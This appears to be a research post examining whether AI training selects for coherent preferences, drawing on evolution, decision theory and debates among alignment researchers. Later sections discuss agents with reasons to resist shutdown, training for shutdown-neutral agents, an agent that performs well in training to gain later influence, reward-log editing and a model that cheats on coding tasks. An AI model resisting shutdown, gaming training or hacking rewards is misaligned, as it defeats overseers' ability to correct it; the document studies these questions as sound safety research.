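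*genes did misalignment first*, a post comparing evolution with AI training, mentions that Oly Sourbut has worked out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically equivalent. Roughly, if mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and the standard of fitness never changes, successful mutations will on average point in the direction in which fitness increases fastest. Real evolution doesn't meet these conditions exactly.

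Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes both processes with one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Δθ is the change in a model's weights, or in the average traits of a population. The force f measures how performance depends on each weight or trait, and M determines how strongly the system responds in each direction. The other two terms are bias and random noise. In a population, Mf is Lande and Arnold's Pβ. As the population's traits converge to a single point, the regression slopes become the slopes that gradient descent uses. In the simplest kind of gradient descent, M multiplies every slope by the same step size.

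A gradient update to one model is not literally selection under Sober's definition, because there are no competing individuals. But it is selection in a broader sense, because it strengthens some traits according to how they affect a score. We can use the broader sense without assuming that everything true of populations is true of a single model.

### How training can carry coherence along

We can use the gradient to calculate how fast coherence changes. Let L be the loss and C a smooth measure of coherence, such as one based on the probabilities a model gives its possible answers. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change if we increased each weight slightly, and ∇C does the same for coherence.

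Gradient flow is an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights θ always move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

dθ/dt = −∇L

By the chain rule, coherence then changes at the rate

dC/dt = ∇C · dθ/dt = −∇C · ∇L

The dot means that we multiply the two entries for each weight and add the results. Coherence increases if the weight changes that lower the loss also, on balance, make the model more coherent. This is selection of coherence in the broad sense, but it doesn't imply selection for coherence, as we can see from a model with only two weights.

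Call the weights a and b, and let both start at 0. The model's skill is a, and its coherence is 0.6a + 0.8b. Suppose first that the loss depends only on skill:

L = ½(1 − a)²

At the start, ∇L is (−1, 0) and ∇C is (0.6, 0.8), so coherence increases at a rate of 0.6. Training raises a to 1 and leaves b alone, so the model ends up with a coherence of 0.6. But we could make the model much more or much less coherent by changing b, without changing the loss, so coherence was only carried along.

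Now suppose that the loss depends on coherence instead:

L = 0.3(1 − C)²

At the start, ∇L is (−0.36, −0.48), and coherence again increases at a rate of 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.6. This time, changing b changes the loss. The formula gives the same rate in both cases, just as the shift in coherence was 0.3 in both rows of the table. To find out whether coherence is selected for, we have to ask how the loss would change if coherence changed and skill didn't.

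In this example, coherence and skill are linked because both depend on weight a. The overlap between their gradients, 0.6, has the same role as the correlation between traits in Lande and Arnold's equation. A trait can hitchhike in a network without a population, as long as the same weights affect several traits.

The training method can affect how strongly a trait hitchhikes. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, adjusts the step size for each weight, which changes M in Frank's equation. If it took larger steps in weights that affect both skill and coherence, coherence would increase faster, even though the loss would not depend on coherence any more than before.

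Frank's bias term b can include changes unrelated to performance, so an implicit prior could enter through it. For example, developers sometimes add a pressure towards small weights. If networks with small weights happened to have more consistent preferences, this pressure would make a model more coherent even if coherence and skill had no weights in common. The starting weights are also part of the prior, but they are set before any of the changes the equation describes.

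### Changing the tasks or the training

Another way to separate the structures is to change the filter while keeping the models the same. Svensson gives a hypothetical example in which crowding favours large voles and predators favour small ones. A biologist could compare places with different numbers of voles and predators to learn whether body size matters and why.

Jeler discusses a real example in water boatmen. Large bodies helped males compete with each other, but when females chose, large males did better only because they tended to have large palae. Body size therefore caused success in competition between males, but was only carried along with palae size in female choice.

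For AI models, the four structures predict different results if developers repeat training from the same starting point with one change. The table shows the results expected when only one of the structures is present.

| Change | Direct test | Useful coherence | Common cause | Implicit prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any test of coherence | Coherence stops increasing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
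| Make inconsistent choices cost nothing in the tasks | No effect | Coherence stops increasing | No effect if capability grows as before | No effect |
| Reward a narrow skill that does little for general capability | No effect | Coherence increases if the skill needs it | Coherence increases little | No effect |
| Use pretraining data with less consistent preferences | Later selection can restore coherence | Later selection can restore coherence | Coherence recovers as capability grows | Coherence falls and stays low |

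The second change is the best way to tell useful coherence from a common cause, but it is hard to make without affecting other things. A developer could let the shopping agent undo any trade for free, so that circular preferences would no longer waste money. But this might also make the task easier, and the agent might then learn less from it. Coherence could then stop increasing because capability had stopped increasing. The developer would have to check that the agent still improved as much at other things, such as arithmetic and remembering its budget.

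The timing of the change also matters. If a developer removes the disadvantage of inconsistency after training, a coherent agent may well stay coherent because nothing is pushing it to change. That would not show that coherence had been useless. An animal's heart also remains when a machine takes over pumping its blood, even though the heart had been useful.

The structures also make different predictions about choices that never come up in training. If coherence was useful for buying groceries, the agent need not be consistent about yachts, unless one part of the network handles all its preferences. If a common cause such as general capability makes models coherent, we might expect consistency to extend to choices that no task has scored. But a test on yachts alone would not tell the structures apart, because pretraining could have made the agent consistent about yachts before it was trained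 to buy groceries.

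## Why would rewarding good performance favour coherent preferences?

An agent that keeps undoing its own work wastes time or money, which lowers its score if a filter scores agents on their results. This is the main argument that coherence is useful and not just carried along.

Ngo and Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, discussed the argument in an online dialogue in September 2021. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It ends up with one apple fewer than it started with and has gained nothing in return.

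Suppose training rewards the agent for the apples it ends up with. The updates will weaken whatever led it into the losing trades, and the trades it still makes will fit together better. This happens without any check on the agent's preferences as a whole. Yudkowsky compares it to a long piece of arithmetic. Someone who gets each step right will finish with a true statement about numbers, without checking each step against all the numbers there are. Many small corrections could similarly make an agent's choices consistent, until it behaves roughly as if it had a utility function. Yudkowsky expects this to happen when the tasks are hard enough that you have to "stop stepping on your own feet".

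The example is only about fruit, so it leaves open whether the agent would also become consistent about yachts. Another of Yudkowsky's examples suggests how it could. Our ancestors gained nothing from nuclear power stations, but they did gain from chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the genes that helped with this also enabled their descendants to build power stations. So there was selection of the ability to build power stations, but not selection for it. If consistency about yachts came from training on fruit in the same way, it would be a hitchhiking trait, even if consistency about fruit had been selected for.

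David Udell's *Agency and Coherence*, a post that starts from Yudkowsky's example, applies the argument to a population. It describes simple replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another with some probability. Most sets of reflexes are incoherent. Some replicators turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Others take an unreliable route to a situation when a more reliable one exists. A few never undo their own work, and these more often reach the situations they are heading towards.

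For example, suppose a replicator at A has to pass through B to reach food at C. If it always moves forward, it eats after two moves. If it turns back to A half the times it reaches B, it needs four moves on average, so it gets half as many meals in the same time.

Udell adds the condition that the situation the reflexes lead to has to be good for the replicator. If there were a fire at C instead of food, the replicator that kept turning back would live longer. Similarly, an agent that gave away apples every day would lose more of them than one that gave them away on some days and collected them on others. So coherence raises an agent's score only if the agent already prefers roughly what the filter rewards. In a batch of models with bad aims, the more coherent ones could do worse.

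*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives two everyday examples of waste. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping seats won't get far in either direction. A company that rotates between three chief executives may try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next.

Grace also imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner would now pay $6 a week instead of $5 and be unable to attend the morning classes. The assistant weighed the quality of the membership against its price differently in each choice.

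All of these agents have circular preferences or keep changing how much they value things. The argument is less convincing for completeness, because an agent that can't compare some options may be able to avoid such losses.

### What would remove the incoherence?

Incoherence can be wasteful without anything getting rid of it. Grace describes three ways in which the waste might lead to more coherent agents:

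1. The agent reforms its own preferences.
2. The process that produces the agent, whether design or selection, makes it more coherent.
3. Incoherent agents lose to coherent competitors.

Self-reform is more like someone changing their mind after noticing that their opinions conflict than like a filter. Grace's 2021 summary for the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, lists what self-reform would require. The agent would have to detect the incoherence, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, respond by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent that likes every trade in a cycle could instead conclude that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of good trades.

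Training can work without most of these conditions. A gradient update can weaken a wasteful habit that neither the model nor its developers have detected, if the habit lowers the score and a small change in the weights would reduce it.

Grace's second route includes filters, such as reinforcement learning and the choice among checkpoints. It also includes explicit design, which is not a filter, because a programmer who writes a consistent ranking into a system hasn't selected it from a set of alternatives. Explicit design is closer to an implicit prior.

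The makers of an AI system may also want something other than coherence. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be perfectly coherent and value red balls more on Tuesdays, but you would still want to change it because you want it to share your preferences. AI Impacts doubts that coherence gives you any further reason to reform it.

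If a scoring program scores choices consistently, a model whose preferences match the scores must be coherent about those choices. But a coherent model with different preferences will score badly. Training with such a program could therefore make models more coherent without favouring coherent models in general.

Competition is a filter when it determines which systems people keep using or pay to develop further. Udell argues that competition also makes incoherence more harmful to an agent. In a world without other agents, an incoherent agent loses only when it stumbles into a trap. In competition, coherent agents will look for its inconsistencies and exploit them, as the dean did by repeatedly offering new job contracts. A shopping agent that buys from fixed price lists may never be offered a cycle of trades, but one that haggles with other agents might be.

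Developers mostly train each model on its own, with some exceptions, so Udell thinks training puts less pressure on models to be coherent than a world of scheming competitors would. But even this weaker pressure could add up if training went on for long enough.

### Does coherence rule out any behaviour?

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that we can describe any behaviour at all as maximising expected utility. Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does after each possible history of the world. Then define the utility of taking action *a* after history *h* as follows:

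U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less, so the agent maximises U. The same argument works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit them.

The construction works because it lets the agent care about whole histories. As Grace points out, an airline hasn't cheated you if you pay to fly to Paris and pay again to fly home, because you wanted the trip. Perhaps the fruit trader also wanted that exact series of trades. We could rule this out by requiring preferences to be about the state of the world at a single moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would be like that. People's preferences often aren't like that either;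 for example, someone who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing only the last note.

Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. He objects only to inferring from a system's intelligence that it must pursue goals.

One of Grace's two replies is that an argument can give us reason to expect an outcome without ruling out the others. Coherence may be logically compatible with twitching, but very few agents with ordinary preferences would become twitchers if we made them more coherent. An agent that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades.

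The other reply is that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent. Imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked for now, but only the second couple have a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it. Similarly, we could invent a utility function that a twitching creature maximises, but the creature's real preferences might still conflict, which would give it a reason to change.

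Ngo answered in the comments on Grace's post that nobody has explained what these inner preferences are. Grace describes a preference roughly as something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they take too much damage, but it wouldn't follow that people have health points.

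Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such theorems would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that they might, but wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points.

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. Shah accepts the argument that an agent should maximise expected utility if we assume it cares about fairly simple things, but denies that coherence arguments can show that an intelligent system must care about anything. They then largely agreed that there may be a force that turns weak goals into stronger ones, but that it probably has no effect on a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is in between.

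Ngo is right that we lack a good account of inner preferences, which makes it hard to say whether a particular network is coherent. But training can lower a wasteful agent's score even without such an account. In a later comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky argues that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles. An agent that loved running in circles would lose points too, so training would remove that preference.

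This is a good answer to the claim that training might produce the twitching robot. But it shows that the filter selects against losing apples, whether the agent loses them through incoherence or because it enjoys the trades. The outcome also depends on what the developers score. If they rewarded the agent for each trade, the circular trader would score highest.

Another commenter makes a similar point about markets, using the example of a class of teenagers running a pretend stock exchange. The teenagers don't care about winning and only want prices to hit funny numbers such as 67 or 666, so they leave easy profits for anyone who wants them. Someone else replies that the teenagers would soon run out of money and consistent traders would then dominate the market. Both points are plausible, but the teenagers would go broke even if their preference for funny numbers were perfectly coherent.

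Grace's example of the parked cars presents the opposite problem, because the conflict has no effect on the score. A filter that records only where the cars are gives both couples the same result. When a filter measures only behaviour, an inner conflict can affect the score only by changing behaviour that the filter scores.

Some filters detect more of this behaviour than others. Suppose that two parts of a language model favour different next words, so the model gives the right word a probability of 60% instead of 99%. The model would still get full marks on a test that records only its top answer. But the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.51 at 60% and 0.01 at 99%, so a gradient update would act to reduce the conflict. If the conflict is about yachts and doesn't affect any answer in the training data, resolving it would not change the loss, so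 there is no selection against it.

### How strong is the pressure?

Staying consistent can also slow an agent down, because it may need time to check each choice against its others. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an incoherent one that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. The incoherent agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps.

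The calculation assumes that a single slip ruins the task. The careless agent's chance of completing *n* steps without a slip is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.505 for 68 steps and just under 0.5 for 69. It finishes first whenever it avoids slipping, so it wins more than half of races of up to 68 steps, and the coherent agent wins more than half of longer ones.

In a race like this, any winning margin is enough, so it doesn't matter how much faster the careless agent is. Its speed matters a great deal if the filter counts how many tasks an agent completes in a day. If the agents discover a slip only at the end of a task, the careless agent completes more tasks only when its chance of a clean run is greater than the fraction of the other agent's time that it takes. If it saves 1% of the time, it breaks even on tasks of one step and falls behind on anything longer. The table shows the longest task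 on which it is still ahead.

| Time saved per step | Slips on 1% of steps | Slips on 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 10 steps |
| 10% | 10 steps | 105 steps |
| 20% | 22 steps | 223 steps |
| 50% | 68 steps | 692 steps |

Small improvements also matter more on longer tasks. If an agent reduces its slips from 1% to 0.9% of steps, its chance of completing a 10-step task rises from 90.4% to 91.4%, which is hardly noticeable. On a 68-step task, the chance rises from 50.5% to 54.1%.

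But a task can be too long for the agent to learn much from. An agent that slips on 1% of steps would succeed at a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete success would then have almost nothing to strengthen, so the developers would have to give credit for partial progress or start with shorter tasks.

Task length matters less if the agent can repair its mistakes. If each slip takes three units of time to repair, the careless agent averages 0.99 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 units per step, so it is slower than the coherent agent at any task length. If a repair takes only half a unit, the average is 0.995, and the careless agent is always faster.

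The commenter points out that every real agent is incoherent in this sense, because it always has some chance of making a mistake. But an agent with coherent preferences can still press the wrong button by accident, and it's possible to act on circular preferences without making any such mistake. To apply the example to preferences, we need to know how often the tasks present a choice that reveals inconsistent preferences, and how much the agent loses when they do.

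Suppose our shopping agent has circular preferences between three brands of jam. If it gets the chance to trade in a circle in one task out of 10,000, and loses 20 cents each time, the average loss is 0.002 cents per task. Random differences between training runs could easily hide such a small effect. The agent could also avoid the loss without changing its preferences, for example by never buying back a jar it has traded away. As another commenter on Grace's post notes, a simple fix for one money pump would reduce the pressure to become coherent.

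Grace suspects that the pressure on humans to have coherent preferences has been fairly weak. After hundreds of thousands of years, many people still violate the independence axiom by choosing inconsistently between two pairs of gambles, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. But this may not tell us much about AI. Changing a preference might be easier in a computer than in a brain, and some apparent incoherence may have helped our ancestors, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

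An opponent could repeatedly exploit even a rare inconsistency. A seller who discovered the circular preference for jam could offer the same three trades all day, and the agent might lose 20 cents each time around. The commenter on Udell's post agrees that the 68-step calculation no longer applies once coherent agents can exploit incoherent ones. But a coherent agent able to do this has to arise first, and until then incoherent agents may have the advantage.

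## Can an agent perform as well without coherent preferences?

The argument from waste depends on incoherent preferences making an agent do worse on something that a filter scores. If an agent can violate one of the axioms and still score as well as a coherent rival, selection for performance won't eliminate it. Completeness seems to be the easiest axiom to violate without scoring worse.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

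In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim, made by many writers on AI safety, that mathematical theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. People also cite the complete class theorem, which is roughly that no other policy dominates an agent's policy if and only if the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But this theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so the claim depends heavily on whether there is a good separate argument for completeness.

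Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but it rules out gaps, where the agent doesn't rank them at all. We can tell indifference from a gap by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when we add a dollar to the egg.

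Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to expose it to a money pump. Suppose the agent owns the egg, and a dealer offers to trade it for the album. The agent has no preference between the two, so it might accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. The agent also has no preference between keeping the album and getting the egg back for a dollar, so it might accept again. It would then have the egg back but be a dollar poorer.

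But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. If it tossed a coin each time, it would lose the dollar only one time in four. Thornley proposes a rule that removes even this risk. Under the rule, the agent never chooses anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. When it gave up the egg, it turned down having the egg and all its money, so it can't buy the egg back for a dollar, and it keeps the album.

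An agent that plans ahead can follow the rule without ever acting against its preferences. Suppose it turns down A to choose between B and C, and it ranks B below A. The rule then requires C, which would go against the agent's preferences only if it ranked C below B. But then it would rank both B and C below A, so it would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

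So a filter that penalised losing the dollar could strengthen either a complete ranking of eggs and albums or a habit of remembering rejected options.

A commenter on Thornley's post replied with a coherence theorem, which the post's title says does not exist. The theorem concerns an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If the agent would pay $3 to move from the first world to the second, and $2 to move from the second to the third, it must demand at least $5 to return to the first. Otherwise a trader could profit by moving it around the loop. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem assumes completeness, because it starts with an agent that has a price for every move.

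### Would the gaps close by themselves?

Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has swapped the egg for the album refuses to pay a dollar to swap back, just as it would if it had preferred the album all along. After enough choices, it might behave like an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can perform as well without coherent preferences as with them. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. It chose its plan arbitrarily, and following the plan doesn't make it prefer hay to water.

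The argument is less convincing when the agent meets options that it had never considered. For one class of these cases, Petersen proves that the agent's behaviour becomes more complete only if new options appear. Even then, the number of options that the agent can't compare permanently limits how complete its behaviour can become, and there are always some sets of options on which it never becomes complete.

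In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell make a more serious challenge. They imagine that the two of them, John and David, share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They receive random offers to trade their pizza for another, and either of them can veto a trade.

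When they have a mushroom pizza, they turn down anchovy because John vetoes it, and when they have an anchovy pizza, they turn down pepperoni because David vetoes it. They could do better by signing a contract in advance under which John gives up his veto on anchovy with some probability and David gives up his veto on pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

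Suppose that without the contract, they would have had each of the three toppings 30 times over 100 evenings and something else ten times. The contract might turn ten of the mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten of the anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They would then have mushroom 20 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 40 times, in effect swapping ten mushroom pizzas for ten pepperoni ones, which they both prefer. The contract also fills the gap in their joint preferences, at least some of the time.

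Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with this kind of gap could gain in the same way. The agent doesn't have to think of the contract, because a designer, evolution or gradient descent could adjust its preferences instead. If so, training could favour complete preferences even in a model that never detects its gaps.

But the contract helps only because John and David consider one offer at a time. If they knew they could exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they could agree to both exchanges without ranking anchovy against anything. Petersen proves more generally that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences without accepting a sure loss or missing a sure gain, provided it compares whole plans and never picks one that it ranks below another. This holds even if the agent is uncertain how things will turn out.

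Suppose a model can't see ahead, and each task begins with a choice between the egg and the album. In some tasks, a model that took the album can later exchange it for the egg plus a dollar. In the others, a model that took the egg can later exchange it for the album plus a dollar. If both kinds of task are equally common, a model that takes the egg with probability *p* misses the extra dollar with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. Training that scored the model on missed dollars would therefore have no effect on the gap.

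If 60% of the tasks are of the first kind, a model that always takes the album misses the dollar only 40% of the time. Training would then make the model favour the album. Real tasks are rarely balanced exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell are probably right that training would close some gaps in short-sighted models. But a model that learned to look ahead would get the dollar every time, and it could do this without closing the gap.

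### A numerical score has no gaps

Thornley's argument is about whether an agent ends up worse off by its own preferences, whereas a filter scores the agent by someone else's. Reinforcement learning usually gives each attempt a single number, so the reward ranks all the outcomes it covers.

Suppose the reward is 100 for the album, 100 for the egg and 99 for the egg minus a dollar. A model with our agent's gap has to choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It hasn't turned anything down yet, so Thornley's rule gives no guidance. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a point on average. Training would push it towards the album until it chose the album reliably.

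A gap in an agent's preferences leaves its reward unaffected only if both options earn the same reward or the tasks never offer the choice between them. This seems to me the main limit on what Thornley's argument implies for training. The argument shows that an agent can have gaps without being exploitable, but gaps can still lower its score on a task when no one is trying to exploit it.

### Is it worth avoiding every possible loss?

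Even cycles can survive in competitive conditions. Many company boards decide by majority vote, for example. Suppose three directors rank their options as follows:

- One prefers opening a shop to paying a dividend, and paying a dividend to repaying debt.
- Another prefers the dividend to the debt, and the debt to the shop.
- The last prefers the debt to the shop, and the shop to the dividend.

A majority then prefers the shop to the dividend, the dividend to the debt, and the debt to the shop. Companies with such boards survive in competitive markets, presumably because the cycle rarely costs them much or because voting has other advantages.

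A money pump does no harm until somebody operates it. The operator must know the victim's preferences, own the right goods and want to take advantage. People who want to take advantage of others usually have easier methods, such as lying about what is for sale or trading on better knowledge of the market, and these also work on victims whose preferences are perfectly coherent.

Coherence also takes effort. In a shop with 1,000 products, an agent has 499,500 pairs to compare and about 166 million groups of three that could contain a cycle, before counting baskets of several products. A developer could use the same training to teach the agent to spot a bad deal, which might improve its score more. We should therefore expect capable agents to be roughly coherent in situations where inconsistency often hurts their performance, and not necessarily anywhere else. This claim is weaker than the claim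 that they will maximise expected utility, but much more plausible.

### Agents trained to have a gap

Thornley has a practical reason to want agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent that prefers a long run to a short one has a reason to resist being switched off, and an agent that prefers a short run has a reason to get itself switched off. Indifference would avoid both problems, but a small extra reward for either length would create a preference. A gap is much less sensitive to such rewards.

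In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to train such agents in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares that the agents moved around. The researchers wanted each agent to pursue its goals effectively within a run of any given length, but to choose at random between lengths. They called their reward DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", because it gives less reward when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length.

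A simplified version shows why this encourages random choice. Suppose an agent does two runs, each of which can be short or long. It earns 1 point for each run in which it does as well as possible for the length it chose, but the second run earns only half a point if it is the same length as the first. If the agent always chooses the same length, it earns 1.5 points. If it can't remember the first run, the best it can do is toss a coin each time. Half the time the lengths will differ, so it earns 1.75 points on average.

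The researchers measure the random choice and the competence separately. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the two measures appear as follows:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins in runs of length l) / (most coins possible on average in length l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

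Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral. In the journal version (2025), they describe this as initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained agents based on deep neural networks. Thorstad reports that these agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality in gridworlds. In their summary of the work, Cullen, Garland and colleagues describe fine-tuning two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same kind of reward.

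But usefulness in this sense is measured only against the best the agent could have done in the same number of steps. Thorstad objects that an agent can often do more good by staying on longer. In the paper's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Suppose the agent can reach one coin in two steps and two coins in five.

| | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent |
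|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the long run | 100% | 50% |
| Neutrality | 0 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 1 | 1 |
| Average number of coins | 2 | 1.5 |

Both agents are perfectly useful by the official measure, but the neutral one collects a quarter fewer coins. If the long run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5. The neutral agent chooses the better length half the time, so it always averages at least half as many coins as the ordinary one, but there is no upper limit on the number of coins it can lose.

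Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that the button affects how long it has to collect coins. Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem and accept that the expected number of coins is closer to what we ordinarily mean by usefulness.

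The neutral agent has a gap in its preferences and isn't merely indifferent, because adding coins to the long run doesn't make it choose that run more often. Whether selection favors this gap depends on the score. The neutral agent loses to the ordinary agent if developers count coins, ties with it if they score only usefulness, and beats it if they use DReST, in which case training selects against a complete ranking of the two lengths. The experiments show that an agent can be competent with a gap in its preferences, but not that ordinary training would preserve the gap.

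### Choices that only look intransitive

Transitivity might also seem dispensable, because maximising fitness can lead an animal to make choices that appear intransitive. Houston, McNamara and colleagues published models of this in 2007 and 2014. A simple invented example shows how it can happen.

An animal has to get through two days. It must avoid predators on both days and find food on at least one. There are three places it might go:

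| Place | Chance of avoiding predators | Chance of finding food |
|---|---|---|
| Burrow | 100% | 20% |
| Wood | 72% | 60% |
| Meadow | 70% | 80% |

We offer it the same two of these places on both days. If it eats on the first day, it should spend the second in the safer place. If it doesn't, it should go where it is most likely to both eat and survive. The chance of doing both is 20% in the burrow, 43.2% in the wood and 56% in the meadow.

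If the choice is between the burrow and the meadow, starting in the burrow gives it a 20% chance of eating and then staying safe. The other 80% of the time, it has to try the meadow on the second day, so its chance of survival is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 64.8%. The same method gives the other figures.

| Places on offer | Survival if it starts in the first | Survival if it starts in the second |
|---|---|---|
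| Burrow, wood | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Wood, meadow | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Meadow, burrow | 63.8% | 64.8% |

The best strategy is to choose the wood over the burrow, the meadow over the wood, and the burrow over the meadow. This makes sense even though it looks like a cycle. The meadow is a good place to go when hungry, so an animal that can go there tomorrow can spend today resting in the burrow. The wood is a worse fallback, so an animal whose only alternative to the burrow is the wood should start looking for food at once. An animal with a fixed ranking of the three places would choose wrongly from at least one pair, and its chance of survival when offered that pair would be about one percentage point lower.

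We can restore coherence by describing the options more fully. The animal is choosing between plans, such as "burrow today, and the meadow tomorrow if I'm hungry", rather than just between the burrow and the meadow. It always picks the plan that gives it the highest chance of survival, so its preferences over plans are transitive and complete.

Shah's twitching robot illustrates that any behavior can count as coherent if the description is flexible enough. That problem doesn't arise here because we worked out the plans' chances of survival from the predators and the food, and could have predicted the animal's choices before seeing any. The example therefore shows that an optimal agent needn't have a fixed ranking of the things we name when we offer it a choice, not that incoherent preferences can be optimal. A coding agent might similarly run a quick test first when a thorough one will still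 be available later, and go straight to the thorough test when it won't.

### Bundles of motivations

An AI could also be consistent within each kind of task but not across them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) explains how training might produce such an AI. The behavioral selection model's basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI that influences what it does. In a robot, for example, one pattern might make grabbing more likely whenever rubbish is in view. A pattern's influence depends on how much it changes the AI's actions, and in how many contexts. A pattern is selected if it gains influence during training.

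Some patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the AI expects to lead to a certain result. The result can be large, such as a world full of paperclips, or small, such as a closing bracket after every opening one.

To work out which patterns training will select, Mallen draws a graph of what an AI's actions cause. In the example, a coding agent's actions affect how many tests its program passes and how highly a second model rates its work. These two results add up to its reward. Reward causes the patterns behind the actions to gain influence, which they keep when the company puts the agent to use. That in turn affects the wider world, including perhaps the number of paperclips. In short:

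actions → tests passed and rating → reward → influence in use → long-term effects

We can place any motivation on this graph and ask whether pursuing it would lead to reward. An agent that wants reward will try to earn it. So will an agent that wants paperclips, if it realises that it must do well in training to have any influence later. An agent that wants a high number in its reward log will do well if it gets the number by passing tests, but not if it edits the log.

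A third kind of agent cares about none of these things in general, but has separate motivations to pass correct tests, to pass faulty tests when there are any, and to please the model that rates its work. If these motivations have the right strengths, the agent will take the same actions in training as one that wants only reward, and so earn the same reward. Mallen calls this an optimal kludge. Some of the motivations may be active only in certain contexts. Mallen mentions a model studied by researchers at Anthropic that cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in conversation.

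Suppose one set of tasks rewards fast programs and another rewards readable ones. An agent could learn to prefer speed in the first set and readability in the second, and earn full reward in both. If an owner then asked it to maintain a program that fit both settings, it might rewrite the program for speed, then for readability, then for speed again. The repeated rewrites would waste time, but no training task would have penalised them.

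We could call these preferences coherent by including the setting in the description of each option, as we did with the animal's plans, but here the fuller description is less informative. We could predict what the animal would do with a new pair of places from its chance of survival, whereas knowing what the agent prefers in two settings doesn't help us predict what it will prefer in a third.

### The argument from generality

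Mallen doubts that training will produce very fragmented motivations, mainly because such motivations do badly in new situations. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no motivation tailored to that environment. If it still knows which actions would earn reward, training will strengthen whatever more general motivation leads it to take those actions. Mallen compares this to how language models learn general patterns of language rather than just memorising their training text. A rule that helps with many texts gets strengthened more often than one that helps with a single text.

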